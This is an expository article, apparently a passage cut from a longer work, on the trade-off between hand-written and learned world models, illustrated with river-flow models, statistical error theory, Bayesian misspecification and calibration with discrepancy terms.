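# How much of a world model can be written by hand before accuracy suffers

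## What it means to write a world model by hand

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Examples include the equations behind a weather forecast, a program that works out the board after a chess move, and a neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will show once the arm moves left. People can write such a model themselves from what they know of physics, economics or the rules of the game. They can also leave nearly all of it to a learning algorithm, which adjusts a general-purpose model until its predictions match recorded data. Most working models are partly written by hand and partly learned, and the question is how much a person can write before the predictions get worse.

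People who didn't build a hand-written model can read it, find the assumption behind a prediction and dispute it, and engineers can sometimes prove things about it. These advantages are hard to get any other way. But the model includes only the processes its authors thought of, and nothing in it shows what they missed. A river model that omits leakage into the rock below looks just as complete as one that includes it. A learned model might pick up the leakage from the data even if nobody had thought of it, but the leakage would be encoded somewhere among several hundred thousand numbers, where it would be hard to find.

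The trade-off now matters in practice for AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proving that an AI system is safe relative to an explicit world model. They expect writing the model by hand to give the best understanding of its assumptions and where they apply, but concede that it may be impossible to write an accurate enough model fully by hand when the AI system deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

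### The main terms

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. For AI agents that work through text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define one as a function from a state and a candidate action to a description of the next state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(s_t, a_t)$$

The formula doesn't specify what $\mathcal{M}$ is made of, and Li and colleagues count both trained networks and ordinary computer programs. Other papers define the term differently. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with limited computing power. The survey *World Models* (2026) separates models that forecast future states conditioned on actions from simulators that generate realistic sensory data without necessarily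 allowing interactive control. The broad sense, prediction of change by any means, is useful here because it lets us compare a set of equations and a neural network on the same task. It also fits the field's history. According to *Business World Model* (2026), AI's earliest successes in planning required hand-crafted world models, and researchers were already proposing learned ones by the late twentieth century.

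Hand-written structure is anything in a model that a person sets rather than fitting it to data, such as which variables exist, which laws hold, what form an equation takes, what causes what, or the value of a constant. A hybrid model has some hand-written parts and some learned ones. A process-based model is the traditional scientific kind, in which people write equations for the processes they think matter and usually fit a few constants to data. Strictly speaking, those fitted constants make it slightly hybrid, but people usually reserve "hybrid" for models in which a flexible learner, usually a neural network, makes up a good part of the model.

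### What a person can fix in a model of a river

A catchment is the area of land that drains to one point on a river. Hydrologists want to predict the flow past that point from the weather. Catchments are a good example because hydrologists have modelled them with almost every amount of hand-written structure.

The least a person can fix is the list of inputs and outputs. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) compares models of British rivers. One is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network with memory cells that carry information from one time step to the next. Its inputs were rainfall, temperature, potential evapotranspiration (the water the air would take up if the ground could supply it) and 23 fixed attributes of each catchment, such as its soil and land cover. It had to learn everything between those inputs and the river's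 flow. Even these choices impose some structure, so no model is learned entirely from data. A network that isn't given the temperature cannot learn from it when snow will melt, and memory cells build in the assumption that the past matters.

A person can add a law, such as the conservation of water. Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation*, use a building block that keeps an account of the water in one store:

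$$X_{t+1} = X_t + U_t - O_t - L_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the water in the store at time $t$, $U_t$ the water coming in, $O_t$ the outflow toward the river and $L_t$ the loss to the air. The two outgoing amounts are fractions of what the store holds, $O_t = G^O_t X_t$ and $L_t = G^L_t X_t$, and a small learned function sets each fraction according to conditions. Suppose the store holds 100 millimetres, 10 millimetres of rain arrive, and the learned fractions come out at 0.05 and 0.02. Then 5 millimetres go to the river, 2 go to the air, and 103 remain. Other fractions would give another split, but as long as they lie between 0 and 1 and together do not exceed 1, the account balances. (A true law can still do harm if the data are false. If the gauges miss a tenth of the snowfall, a model that must balance its books has to find the missing water somewhere.)

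The modeller next specifies the stores and the flows between them. Jawad and colleagues' model has five parts, for water caught on leaves, snow, the upper soil, groundwater and the generation of streamflow. A person drew the diagram of which part drains into which, and the data determine how fast each flow runs under which conditions. Specifying the diagram assumes more than conservation alone, because a diagram can conserve all the water and still route it wrongly.

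The modeller must also choose the form of each flow equation. The HBV model, which Swedish hydrologists first ran successfully in 1972, fixes all of these forms in advance. *A retrospective on hydrological catchment modelling* (Seibert and Bergström, 2022) describes a model in which snow melts roughly in proportion to how warm the air is. Rain and meltwater either stay in the soil or pass through it toward the river, and the share that passes depends on how full the soil is. In the usual version that share is $(SM/FC)^{\beta}$, where $SM$ is the water now in the soil, $FC$ is the most it can hold and $\beta$ is a constant. With the soil half full, a quarter of the rain passes through if $\beta$ is 2, and a sixteenth if $\beta$ is 4. Fitting the model to data can change $\beta$ but not the form of the equation. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling* (Farmani, Gupta and colleagues,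 2026) tests how many such hand-written processes are worth including by starting from a single store that conserves water and adding them one at a time.

The last part of the model is its constants. HBV users normally calibrate them, adjusting their values until the computed flow matches the recorded flow. In the 1970s a modeller did this by hand in 10 to 30 runs, each taking about half a day. Advocates of more detailed models have long argued that every constant could, at least in theory, be taken from field measurements, making calibration unnecessary. Seibert and Bergström think most modellers now accept that even these models need some tuning. If every constant were fixed in advance, the whole model would be written by hand, and the flow record would be used only to test it.

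Each additional part of the model that a person fixes by hand leaves less to learn from data. This reduces estimation error, which comes from fitting to limited data. But it may also introduce structural error, which remains however well the other constants are set.

### Ways of joining hand-written and learned parts

A modeller can fix more in some parts of a model than in others. They may trust the snow equation but distrust the groundwater one, and hydrologists have developed several ways to act on that difference.

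The loosest way to combine hand-written and learned parts is to add a learned correction to the hand-written model's output. The hand-written model makes a prediction $y_{\text{phys}}$, a learned model predicts the remaining error $r$, and the forecast is $y_{\text{phys}} + r$. Adombi (2025), in *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology*, calls this additive learning. The hand-written part stays readable, but the forecast may break its laws. For example, the correction can violate conservation of mass by adding water that never fell as rain or snow.

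A learned model can also supply the constants. Shen, Appling and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable modeling to unify machine learning and physical models and advance Geosciences*, express the hand-written model as $y = g(u, x, \theta)$, with states $u$, weather $x$ and constants $\theta$. A network computes $\theta$ from attributes of the place. Some designs let the network reset the constants at every time step, which gives it much more freedom. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues ask whether such a network might cancel the behaviour of the stores that the modeller prescribed, leaving the hand-written part with no real effect.

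A learned part can also replace one process and leave the others unchanged. Adombi describes a farmland model of crop growth, soil water and groundwater in which researchers replaced the groundwater component with a small neural network. The network predicts the groundwater level, which the soil model then uses as its lower boundary. Training a network inside a larger model usually requires rewriting some of the model's code, because the computer has to calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would alter the final error, and most older scientific code does not allow this. Shen and colleagues call models that allow it differentiable.

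Finally, a modeller can build a law into the network itself. The mass-conserving LSTM of *MC-LSTM* (2021) does this for quantities such as mass or energy, and the water account above works the same way. The law is then a hard constraint, meaning that the model's form rules out any violation. A soft constraint only penalises violations during training, by adding the size of the violation, multiplied by a weight, to the data misfit that training minimises. A soft constraint is easier to add to an existing network, but it does not guarantee that the law holds everywhere, as *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out. Adombi adds that the penalty stops acting once training ends. If someone then sinks a new well into the aquifer, nothing in the trained network forces its predictions to obey the law under the new conditions.

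### What "accurate" can mean

Whether hand-written structure costs accuracy depends heavily on which accuracy one has in mind. The usual measure is average error under familiar conditions. Hydrologists fit a model to some years of record and score it on other years from the same river, most often with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q_t - \hat{Q}_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_t - \bar{Q})^2}$$

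where $Q_t$ is the observed flow, $\hat{Q}_t$ the prediction and $\bar{Q}$ the average observed flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. Because the errors enter as squares, flood peaks weigh heavily and dry spells hardly count, so even this one sense of accuracy contains a choice about what matters.

Error under distribution shift is a separate kind of error, which arises when people use a model in conditions that differ from those it was fitted on, such as a warmer climate, a new dam or a region without gauges. Sometimes people use a model specifically to predict what would happen in such conditions. Swedish engineers use HBV to work out how large a flood a dam's spillway must survive, and Seibert and Bergström report that these computed floods are often more than twice the highest ever observed. The model's accuracy for floods that large can't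 be judged from its score on ordinary years.

A user may also want quantities that the model was never trained on. Shen and colleagues give the example of attributing a flood to saturated soil in a place where nobody measured soil moisture. A network trained only on streamflow outputs only streamflow, while a process-based model computes soil water, snow and evaporation along the way and can report them. Those numbers may be wrong, and checking them takes independent measurements.

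A world model can also be judged by how useful it is for choosing actions. The team at Shanghai AI Laboratory warns that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it does not preserve hidden states or the effects of interventions. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish between the accuracy of a single predicted step, consistency over many steps, and benefit to the agent. Even if a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets a run of 100 steps entirely right only about 37% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

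A model can do well on one of these and badly on another because its errors can cancel. Suppose a river model underestimates evaporation and overestimates leakage into the ground, so that the predicted flow is right even though both hidden quantities are wrong. In a warmer climate, evaporation rises but leakage does not, so the two errors no longer offset each other and the predicted flow is wrong too.

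Actions raise a different problem because records reflect the habits of the people who acted. If operators run drainage pumps only when the water is high, the data will associate running pumps with high water. A model fitted to that association can predict water levels very well while the operators keep their habit, but using it to prevent a flood could lead them to switch the pumps off. A cruder model that correctly represents how the pumps affect the water would have a larger average error but lead to better decisions. Similarly, a model that underestimates every flow by 20% may still rank the ways of running a reservoir in the right order.

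### What kinds of evidence there are

No single kind of study can cover all of this. Mathematical theory can show when fixing structure must help or hurt as data accumulate, but only under assumptions that it cannot verify for a particular river or market. Controlled experiments come closer, because researchers change one hand-written part while keeping the data and the test the same. They can then attribute a difference in error to that part, at least in the domain they tested. Such domains include river flow, simple physical systems with known symmetries, and tasks where programs combine explicit rules with neural networks.

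Forecasting systems used daily, such as those for weather, show which methods work at full scale and under real deadlines. But rival systems differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to attribute their performance to any one design choice. For human behaviour, where there are no trusted equations to start from, researchers can train a flexible model on the same data as a hand-written theory and use its accuracy to estimate how much of the behaviour is predictable. The gap between the model's accuracy and the theory's then roughly measures how much the theory leaves out.

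The histories of large hand-built systems are single cases without a control group, but they are the main source on what it takes to write and maintain a model for decades, which short experiments cannot show. These histories do not separate the labour of writing rules from the limits of rules themselves. World models that language models write as code help to separate the two, because writing them takes little human labour but the result is still an explicit program. Proposals for safety guarantees mostly supply a standard for what a world model would have to get right before anyone could base a proof on it.

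## What theory predicts about structure, data and error

Statisticians can put numbers on the trade-off between writing a model by hand and learning it from data. Suppose a model predicts some quantity, and we score it by its average squared error on new cases from the same conditions. That error splits into three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{structural error} + \text{estimation error}$$

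Structural error comes from a model's form, and estimation error comes from fitting its constants to a limited sample. Noise is the variation in outcomes among cases with identical inputs, so no model that uses only those inputs can remove it. What counts as noise therefore depends partly on the model's inputs. If a river model's inputs leave out the pumping schedule of a nearby well, the well's effect on the river is noise for that model, although a model with the schedule could predict it.

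### How the best model changes with the amount of data

In ordinary linear regression, each constant fitted to $n$ observations adds roughly $1/n$ of the noise variance to the error. If we take the noise variance as the unit, the excess error (the error above the noise) follows a rule of thumb:

$$\text{excess error} \approx \text{structural error} + \frac{\text{number of fitted constants}}{n}$$

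In an invented example, three models describe the same river. The hand-written model has a structural error of 0.04 and 3 fitted constants. The hybrid has a structural error of 0.005 and 60 constants, and the flexible model has no structural error but 300 constants.

| Observations | Hand-written | Hybrid | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.046 | 0.125 | 0.600 |
| 5,000 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.060 |
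| 50,000 | 0.040 | 0.0062 | 0.0060 |
| 500,000 | 0.040 | 0.0051 | 0.0006 |

The hand-written model beats the hybrid as long as $0.04 + 3/n$ is less than $0.005 + 60/n$, which holds up to $n = 57/0.035$, or about 1,600 observations. The hybrid is then best until $240/n$ falls to 0.005, at 48,000 observations, and beyond that the flexible model is best. If each observation were an independent daily reading from one river, the hand-written model would be best for the first four and a half years, and the flexible one only after 131 years. Pooling the records of hundreds of rivers makes the flexible model the best choice much sooner, provided the rivers are similar enough for one model to fit them all.

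The rule is crude and works only when observations far outnumber constants. For regression with normally distributed inputs, the exact excess error from fitting $p$ constants is $p/(n-p-1)$. The flexible model's excess error at 500 observations would therefore be 1.5 rather than the 0.6 the rule gives, and it grows without limit as $n$ falls toward 300. With fewer observations than constants, many settings fit the data perfectly, and the error can fall again if the modeller picks the one with the smallest constants, a pattern known as double descent. Counting constants is also misleading for neural networks, because training is more likely to reach some settings than others, and a network can predict well with more weights than observations. Successive days on a river also resemble each other, so 1,600 days carry less information than 1,600 independent readings.

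The formula describes structural error only under the conditions that produced the data, which is its most serious omission for a world model. An equation in which snow melts in proportion to warmth may be nearly right at 3 degrees and badly wrong at 15. A modeller therefore can't use the table to decide which of the three models to trust in a warmer climate.

### True and false constraints

Suppose rain on a catchment either runs to the river, returns to the air or stays in the ground. Fitting the three shares separately takes three constants. A modeller who requires them to add up to 1 has two left to fit. If no water leaks away, the best values of the three shares already add up to 1, so the structural error doesn't change and the estimation error falls by about $1/n$. If a tenth of the water seeps into deep rock and is lost, the true shares add up to 0.9, and the restricted model can't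 match them with any amount of data.

A false constraint can still improve accuracy when there are few observations. Suppose the true coefficient on an input is 1.0 and the modeller fixes it at 0.9. If the input has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the other inputs, this adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ of structural error and removes $1/n$ of estimation error, so total error falls if there are fewer than 100 observations. Fixing the coefficient at its true value would never increase error, but its benefit also shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. A true law therefore helps accuracy most where data are scarce, at least when the model is used in familiar conditions.

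The cleanest theorems on true constraints concern symmetries. A symmetry is a change to the inputs that leaves the right answer the same (invariance) or changes it in a matching way (equivariance). For example, a truck's fuel use depends on the total weight of its 20 crates, not on their order in a list. Ordinary regression would fit 20 separate coefficients, whereas a model with the symmetry built in fits one coefficient for all the crates.

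Earlier mathematical work had mostly bounded the worst case, which left open the possibility that ordinary training picks up the symmetry without help. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated the gain exactly for linear regression. They assume that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, that the noise is unrelated to the inputs, and that the true relationship really has the symmetry. They then average the fitted model over all the symmetric versions of its input. With $d$ inputs and $n > d+1$ observations, the error falls on average by

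$$\sigma^2\,\frac{m}{n-d-1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $m$ is the number of dimensions that the symmetry removes from the space of possible models. For reordering, $m = d-1$. With 20 crates and 121 trips, the excess error drops from 0.20 to 0.01 of the noise variance. A weaker symmetry buys much less. If all the modeller knows is that flipping the sign of one input makes no difference, then $m = 1$ and the excess error falls only from 0.20 to 0.19.

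Part of the argument also holds for nonlinear models. If the target has a symmetry and the input distribution shares it, averaging any predictor over that symmetry lowers its expected squared error by exactly the squared size of the predictor's asymmetric part. For a trained neural network, the size of that part has to be measured by experiment.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, studied methods closer to neural networks: kernel regression, which predicts from a new case's similarity to past ones, and networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed. Their inputs are spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere or the corners of a cube, and the target can be any function with the symmetry built into the method. If sliding a signal of $d$ pixels sideways (with wrap-around) doesn't change the answer, building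 in that symmetry cuts the data needed by a factor of about $d$. To learn a quadratic function of 100 pixels with this symmetry, an ordinary kernel method needs on the order of $100^2 = 10{,}000$ observations, and the invariant one needs on the order of 100.

Mei and colleagues also compared ways of building in the symmetry. Training an ordinary kernel method on every shifted copy of each example gives the same gain as using an invariant kernel, so a person can supply this knowledge through the data without changing the model's form. Averaging the predictions after training gives no significant gain. This is consistent with Elesedy and Zaidi's result because the error has a different source in each setting. In their regression case, averaging removes noise that the model has fitted. In Mei and colleagues' setting, most of the error comes from complicated parts of the target that the model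 hasn't learned yet, and averaging its predictions can't supply them.

### Bayesian inference when every hypothesis is false

A modeller who is unsure of the right constants, or of which store drains into which, can write down many versions and use data to choose between them. Bayesian inference does this by giving each hypothesis a starting probability, multiplying it by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, and rescaling so that the results sum to 1. If one of the hypotheses is true, then under fairly mild conditions its probability approaches 1 as data accumulate. But probably none of the hypotheses in a hand-written set is exactly true.

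The process then usually settles on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

$$D(P^* \,\|\, P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P^*}\!\left[\log \frac{p^*(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\right]$$

Here $p^*$ is the true probability of an outcome $y$, $p_\theta$ is its probability under hypothesis $\theta$, and the average is over outcomes drawn from $p^*$. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, independently, and the only hypotheses are 50% and 80%. Their divergences are 0.020 and 0.105. Each day of data therefore adds on average 0.085 to the log odds in favour of 50%, and after 100 days the odds are typically near 5,000 to 1. The modeller becomes practically certain of a false hypothesis because the only alternative is further from the truth.

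In a model with a fixed, finite number of constants, more data reduces the effect of poorly chosen starting probabilities but generally not the effect of a wrong model, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. The stated uncertainty is also unreliable, because a 95% interval need not contain even the closest available value 95% of the time. Closeness here is measured by a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a hypothesis for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. A few freak floods can therefore determine which river model counts as closest, even if another predicts ordinary days better.

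Sometimes inference doesn't even settle on the closest hypothesis within any reasonable amount of data. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example, in which polynomials were fitted to data whose true average was zero everywhere. Each data point depended on a fair coin flip. On heads, the point had a random position between −1 and 1 and a noisy value around zero. On tails, its position and value were both exactly 0. Every candidate model falsely assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The candidates included the flat line at zero, which had a substantial prior probability and was the best of them in both Kullback–Leibler divergence and squared error. Yet as the sample grew, the inference shifted weight to increasingly complicated curves, and predictions got worse.

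This happens because Bayesian predictions mix many hypotheses, and the mixture can imitate noise that varies from place to place even if no single hypothesis can. For example, a set of wiggly curves can do this if they all pass near the point (0, 0) and fan out elsewhere. The mixture then assigns the data a higher probability, but its average prediction gets worse. In further experiments with 50 or 100 candidate inputs, of which only 4 mattered, Bayesian inference recovered only at very large sample sizes, and it needed more data with 100 candidates than with 50. The extra candidates did no harm when the noise assumption was correct. People who doubt a hand-written model usually add more alternatives, but here that made the problem worse.

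Grünwald and van Ommen propose weakening the data's influence by raising the probability of the data to a power below 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Their method estimates the power from the data (about 0.4 in one example with 100 points). It predicted far better than standard inference when the model was wrong and almost as well when the model was right. They admit they chose the example to cause trouble, and it is unclear whether real data often behave this way. But the candidate curves included the true one, and the false assumption, which concerned only the noise, is one that modellers routinely make.

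### The discrepancy term

Scientists who work with simulators (hand-written models run as computer programs) have another way to allow for a wrong form, which is to put the error into the equation. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, introduced the approach that most later work builds on. In a slightly simplified form,

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

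where $z_i$ is an observation made under conditions $x_i$, $\eta$ is the simulator with constants $\theta$, $\delta$ is the discrepancy between the simulator and reality, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. This resembles the learned correction that hydrologists add to a river model's output, with probabilities attached. Kennedy and O'Hagan describe the unknown $\delta$ by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby conditions tend to have similar values.

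*Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) shows what happens without the extra term, using the example of a machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The simulator is a straight line, $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency before friction. The true value of $\beta$ is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. This curve bends so gently that it takes a lot of data to distinguish it from a straight line.

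O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, lists the estimates of $\beta$ that come from fitting the straight line alone. With 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, so the true value is three standard deviations away. With 91 observations, the estimate is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, and the true value is more than six standard deviations away. Unlimited data would give 0.565 with no uncertainty. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts observed. Unlimited data would give 0.605 at efforts between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 between 2 and 6. When the estimate of a physical constant changes with the range of the data, that is a useful sign that the form of the model is wrong.

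When an equation is incomplete, a fitted constant often predicts better than the true one. At an effort of 6, the machine does 3.0 units of work. The straight line predicts 3.4 with the fitted constant of 0.565 and 3.9 with the true constant of 0.65. The fitted constant is lower because it partly compensates for the friction that the equation omits. Using carefully measured constants in an incomplete equation can therefore reduce accuracy, which may be part of why detailed river models still need tuning. But the fitted constant is wrong for predicting the effects of changes to the machine. If an engineer removed the friction, the machine would do 3.9 units of work, and the fitted model would still predict 3.4.

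O'Hagan's other example is an object that warms in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. A simulator fitted to 91 readings taken before the temperature peaked puts the peak at 19.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, but the real peak is 12.2.

Adding the discrepancy term to the machine model solves only part of the problem. Predictions at efforts inside the range of the data become accurate and improve as observations accumulate. The estimate of $\beta$ has a much wider and more realistic margin of uncertainty, but it still misses 0.65, and more data don't narrow the margin. Beyond the range of the data, there is no information about $\delta$, so the predictions return to the straight line.

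### Why data alone cannot separate the simulator from its discrepancy

With any value of $\beta$, the simulator plus a discrepancy can reproduce the machine perfectly, because the discrepancy is defined as whatever is left over. For $\beta = 0.5$, it is $\delta(x) = 0.65x/(1+0.05x) - 0.5x$. Observations show only the sum of $\beta x$ and $\delta(x)$. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, point out that the constants and the discrepancy remain undetermined even if one knows both reality and the simulator completely. They propose estimating, instead of the physical value, the constant that makes the simulator fit best on average. That constant is well defined, but for the machine it is about 0.565, with the faults just described.

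Estimating the physical constant correctly requires some prior knowledge of the discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions about the missing friction. In O'Hagan's version, the discrepancy and its slope are both zero at zero effort, and the discrepancy is falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer might know this about friction, but for many systems nobody has such knowledge, and *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) notes how hard it is to obtain. Its method needs only an assumption about the discrepancy's average over a chosen range. Assuming that the average is zero over efforts from 0.2 to 4 gives an estimated efficiency near 0.57. Assuming it only for efforts from 0.2 to 1, where friction hardly matters, gives about 0.63.

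In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) extended this method and applied it to the mirrors used to print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Their calibrated model accurately predicted how the mirrors respond at temperatures far above those in its training data, where existing methods did much worse. But the method still relies on assumed averages for the discrepancy, which are zero by default. According to *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), measuring several outputs at once, or the same output under several operating conditions, can also help. A change in one constant then has to explain all the measurements together, so it is harder to mistake the discrepancy for such a change.

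A learned correction can make a hybrid model's forecasts excellent without making its physical constants more accurate. In a river model, for example, the soil and groundwater constants may reflect what the correction left unexplained rather than the actual properties of the catchment.

### How errors grow over a long prediction

Hand-written laws mostly describe how things change from one moment to the next, so a long forecast means applying the model again and again to its own output. Each step starts from a slightly wrong state and adds a new error. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) derives a standard bound on the result. If the starting error is $e_0$, each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and one step of the true system can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most $L$, then after $h$ steps

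$$e_h \le L^h e_0 + \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1})$$

When $L$ is below 1, old errors shrink at each step. A water store that loses 7% of its contents each day keeps 93% of any error, so a mistake of 10 millimetres in the starting level shrinks to about 1 millimetre in a month. If the model also makes a fresh error of 1 millimetre every day, the total never exceeds about 14 millimetres once the starting error has faded. The bound on the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps when $L$ equals 1, and exponentially when $L$ is above 1. With a perfect start and an error of 0.01 per step, the bound after 50 steps is 0.1 for $L = 0.9$, 0.5 for $L = 1$ and 11.6 for $L = 1.1$.

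These are worst cases. If the one-step errors have random signs, they partly cancel, and for $L = 1$ their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Errors from an omitted process seldom cancel. For example, a model that leaves out leakage overestimates the water in the store every day, so a structural error that looks negligible in a one-day test can dominate a season-long forecast.

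In a chaotic system, nearby states separate exponentially on average, although they stay within bounds. If differences double every day, a starting error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten days, and measuring the starting state ten times more precisely delays this by only about three days. This would be true even if every hand-written equation were perfect, because the term $L^h e_0$ remains when $\epsilon$ is zero. Better structure reduces the error added at each step, but past a certain horizon no model, hand-written or learned, can predict which state the system will be in, though long-run averages may still be predictable.

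Tests of learned models show both patterns. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), MoSim, a model that computes each state only from the previous one, had fairly low error over short horizons, but its error grew exponentially over long ones. On a task with a spinning object, error fell at longer horizons, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

A learned model can predict the state at a distant time directly instead of step by step. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that this can help where small differences grow, as they do when a robot's hand makes contact with objects, but that the direct relationship becomes harder to learn as the horizon gets longer. It's also harder to write by hand, because a person may know the law for the next instant but have no formula for the state a hundred steps later. Accumulating error also makes safety proofs harder, since a guarantee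 over a long period has to allow for the model's error at every step.

### The unknown size of structural error

The crossover points of 1,600 and 48,000 observations came from invented structural errors. If the hand-written model's structural error had been 0.01 instead of 0.04, it would have remained more accurate than the hybrid up to 11,400 observations. The structural error for a real river or economy can't be derived from a theorem, because it depends on how the world differs from the model.

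Data can only partly determine the structural error. As observations accumulate, a hand-written model's error levels off at the sum of noise and structural error, and that total doesn't show how much each contributes. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) describes how, even with a discrepancy term in the model, a limited sample may fit about equally well with large noise and a small discrepancy or with small noise and a large discrepancy. A flexible model trained on the same inputs gives a lower limit on the structural error. If the hand-written model levels off at an error of 1.04 and the flexible one reaches 1.003 on fresh data, the noise can't be more than 1.003, so the structural error is at least 0.037. If the flexible model does no better, the hand-written form may be nearly right, or the flexible model may have had too little data. This comparison isn't possible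 for conditions that nobody has observed yet, so a modeller can only use domain knowledge to judge how wrong the equations might be.

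## Controlled experiments on river-flow models

Researchers have to measure structural error by experiment, and river flow is unusually well suited to this. The public CAMELS datasets hold several decades of daily weather and flow, along with fixed attributes, for 671 catchments in the United States and another 671 in Great Britain. Hydrologists have refined their hand-written models since the 1970s, so a bad score is unlikely to come from careless design, and the LSTM provides a strong learned model to compare them with. Researchers usually compute the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow) for each catchment and report the median.

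An LSTM updates each of its memory cells every day:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is new content computed from the day's weather. The fractions $i_t$ and $f_t$, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the new content enters the cell and how much of the old content stays. The cell resembles a water store with an inflow and a leak, but its contents have no units, can be negative and don't have to conserve mass.

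The mass-conserving LSTM turns the cells into real water stores, measured in millimetres:

$$m_t = R_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,x_t, \qquad q_t = o_t\,m_t, \qquad c_t = m_t - q_t$$

The day's rain $x_t$ enters the cells in shares $i_t$ that add up to 1. $R_t$ then moves water between cells without changing the total, and each cell releases a fraction $o_t$ of what it holds. Temperature and the other inputs affect these fractions but add no water. The predicted flow is the water leaving all the cells except a reserved few, which collect evaporation and other unmeasured losses. The two networks are otherwise similar, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of conserving water.

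### Conserving water when the rainfall data are wrong

Conservation of water is about the safest assumption a hydrologist can write into a model. Yet LSTMs, which don't enforce it, usually predict flow better than conventional models that do. In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that LSTMs might do better because they don't enforce it. Measurements of rain and flow both contain errors, so the recorded water often doesn't balance, and a model that has to balance it is at a disadvantage.

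Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this idea on 531 American catchments. They compared an ordinary LSTM, a mass-conserving LSTM and the Sacramento model, a conventional hand-written model of soil moisture joined to one of snow. They trained each network on all the catchments together and calibrated the Sacramento model separately for each one. They also ran everything twice, with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, that disagree about how much rain fell over the long term. At least one of the two must be wrong. The median NSE over ten test years was:

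| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With Daymet weather data, requiring the network to conserve water lowers accuracy by 0.01, while the gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model is 0.12. With NLDAS data, the gap is 0.07 and conserving water makes no difference at two decimal places. Beven was right that conservation can reduce accuracy, but most of the gap must have another cause. The obvious candidates are the Sacramento model's stores and flow equations, though it was also fitted to one catchment at a time, while the networks were trained on all of them.

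The loss of accuracy from enforcing conservation looks larger on another of the study's measures, mutual information, which is how much a prediction narrows down the observed flow. Pooled over all catchments with Daymet, it is 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the mass-conserving LSTM and 0.33 for the Sacramento model, so conservation accounts for 0.03 of the 0.07 gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model. Frame and colleagues suggest that conservation laws may be a poor foundation for theories of whole catchments, but differences this small are weak support for such a broad claim. They make an exception for models of the whole Earth, where a small unexplained loss could eventually drain the simulated planet of water.

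The harm depends on whether the rainfall data are too high or too low. Suppose 1,000 millimetres of rain fall in a year, of which 300 evaporate and 700 reach the river. If the data show 1,200 millimetres, a mass-conserving LSTM can send the extra 200 to its loss cells and still predict the flow correctly. If they show only 600, it can't predict 700 year after year, even with no evaporation. Even with accurate rainfall data, the same shortfall arises if a spring brings in water from the next valley, because the network has no cells for unmeasured gains. An ordinary LSTM avoids this problem because it can learn that the river carries more water than the rainfall data show.

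Daymet is probably less accurate than NLDAS on total rainfall. The hand-written Sacramento model predicted far too much flow in the eastern United States when it used Daymet, which suggests that Daymet overstates the rain there. Even so, both networks predicted flow better with Daymet than with NLDAS. Daymet's errors follow patterns that a network can learn, and it apparently contains more information about when and where rain fell. The Sacramento model couldn't separate that information from the bias, even after calibration on the biased data.

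### A network that resets the constants

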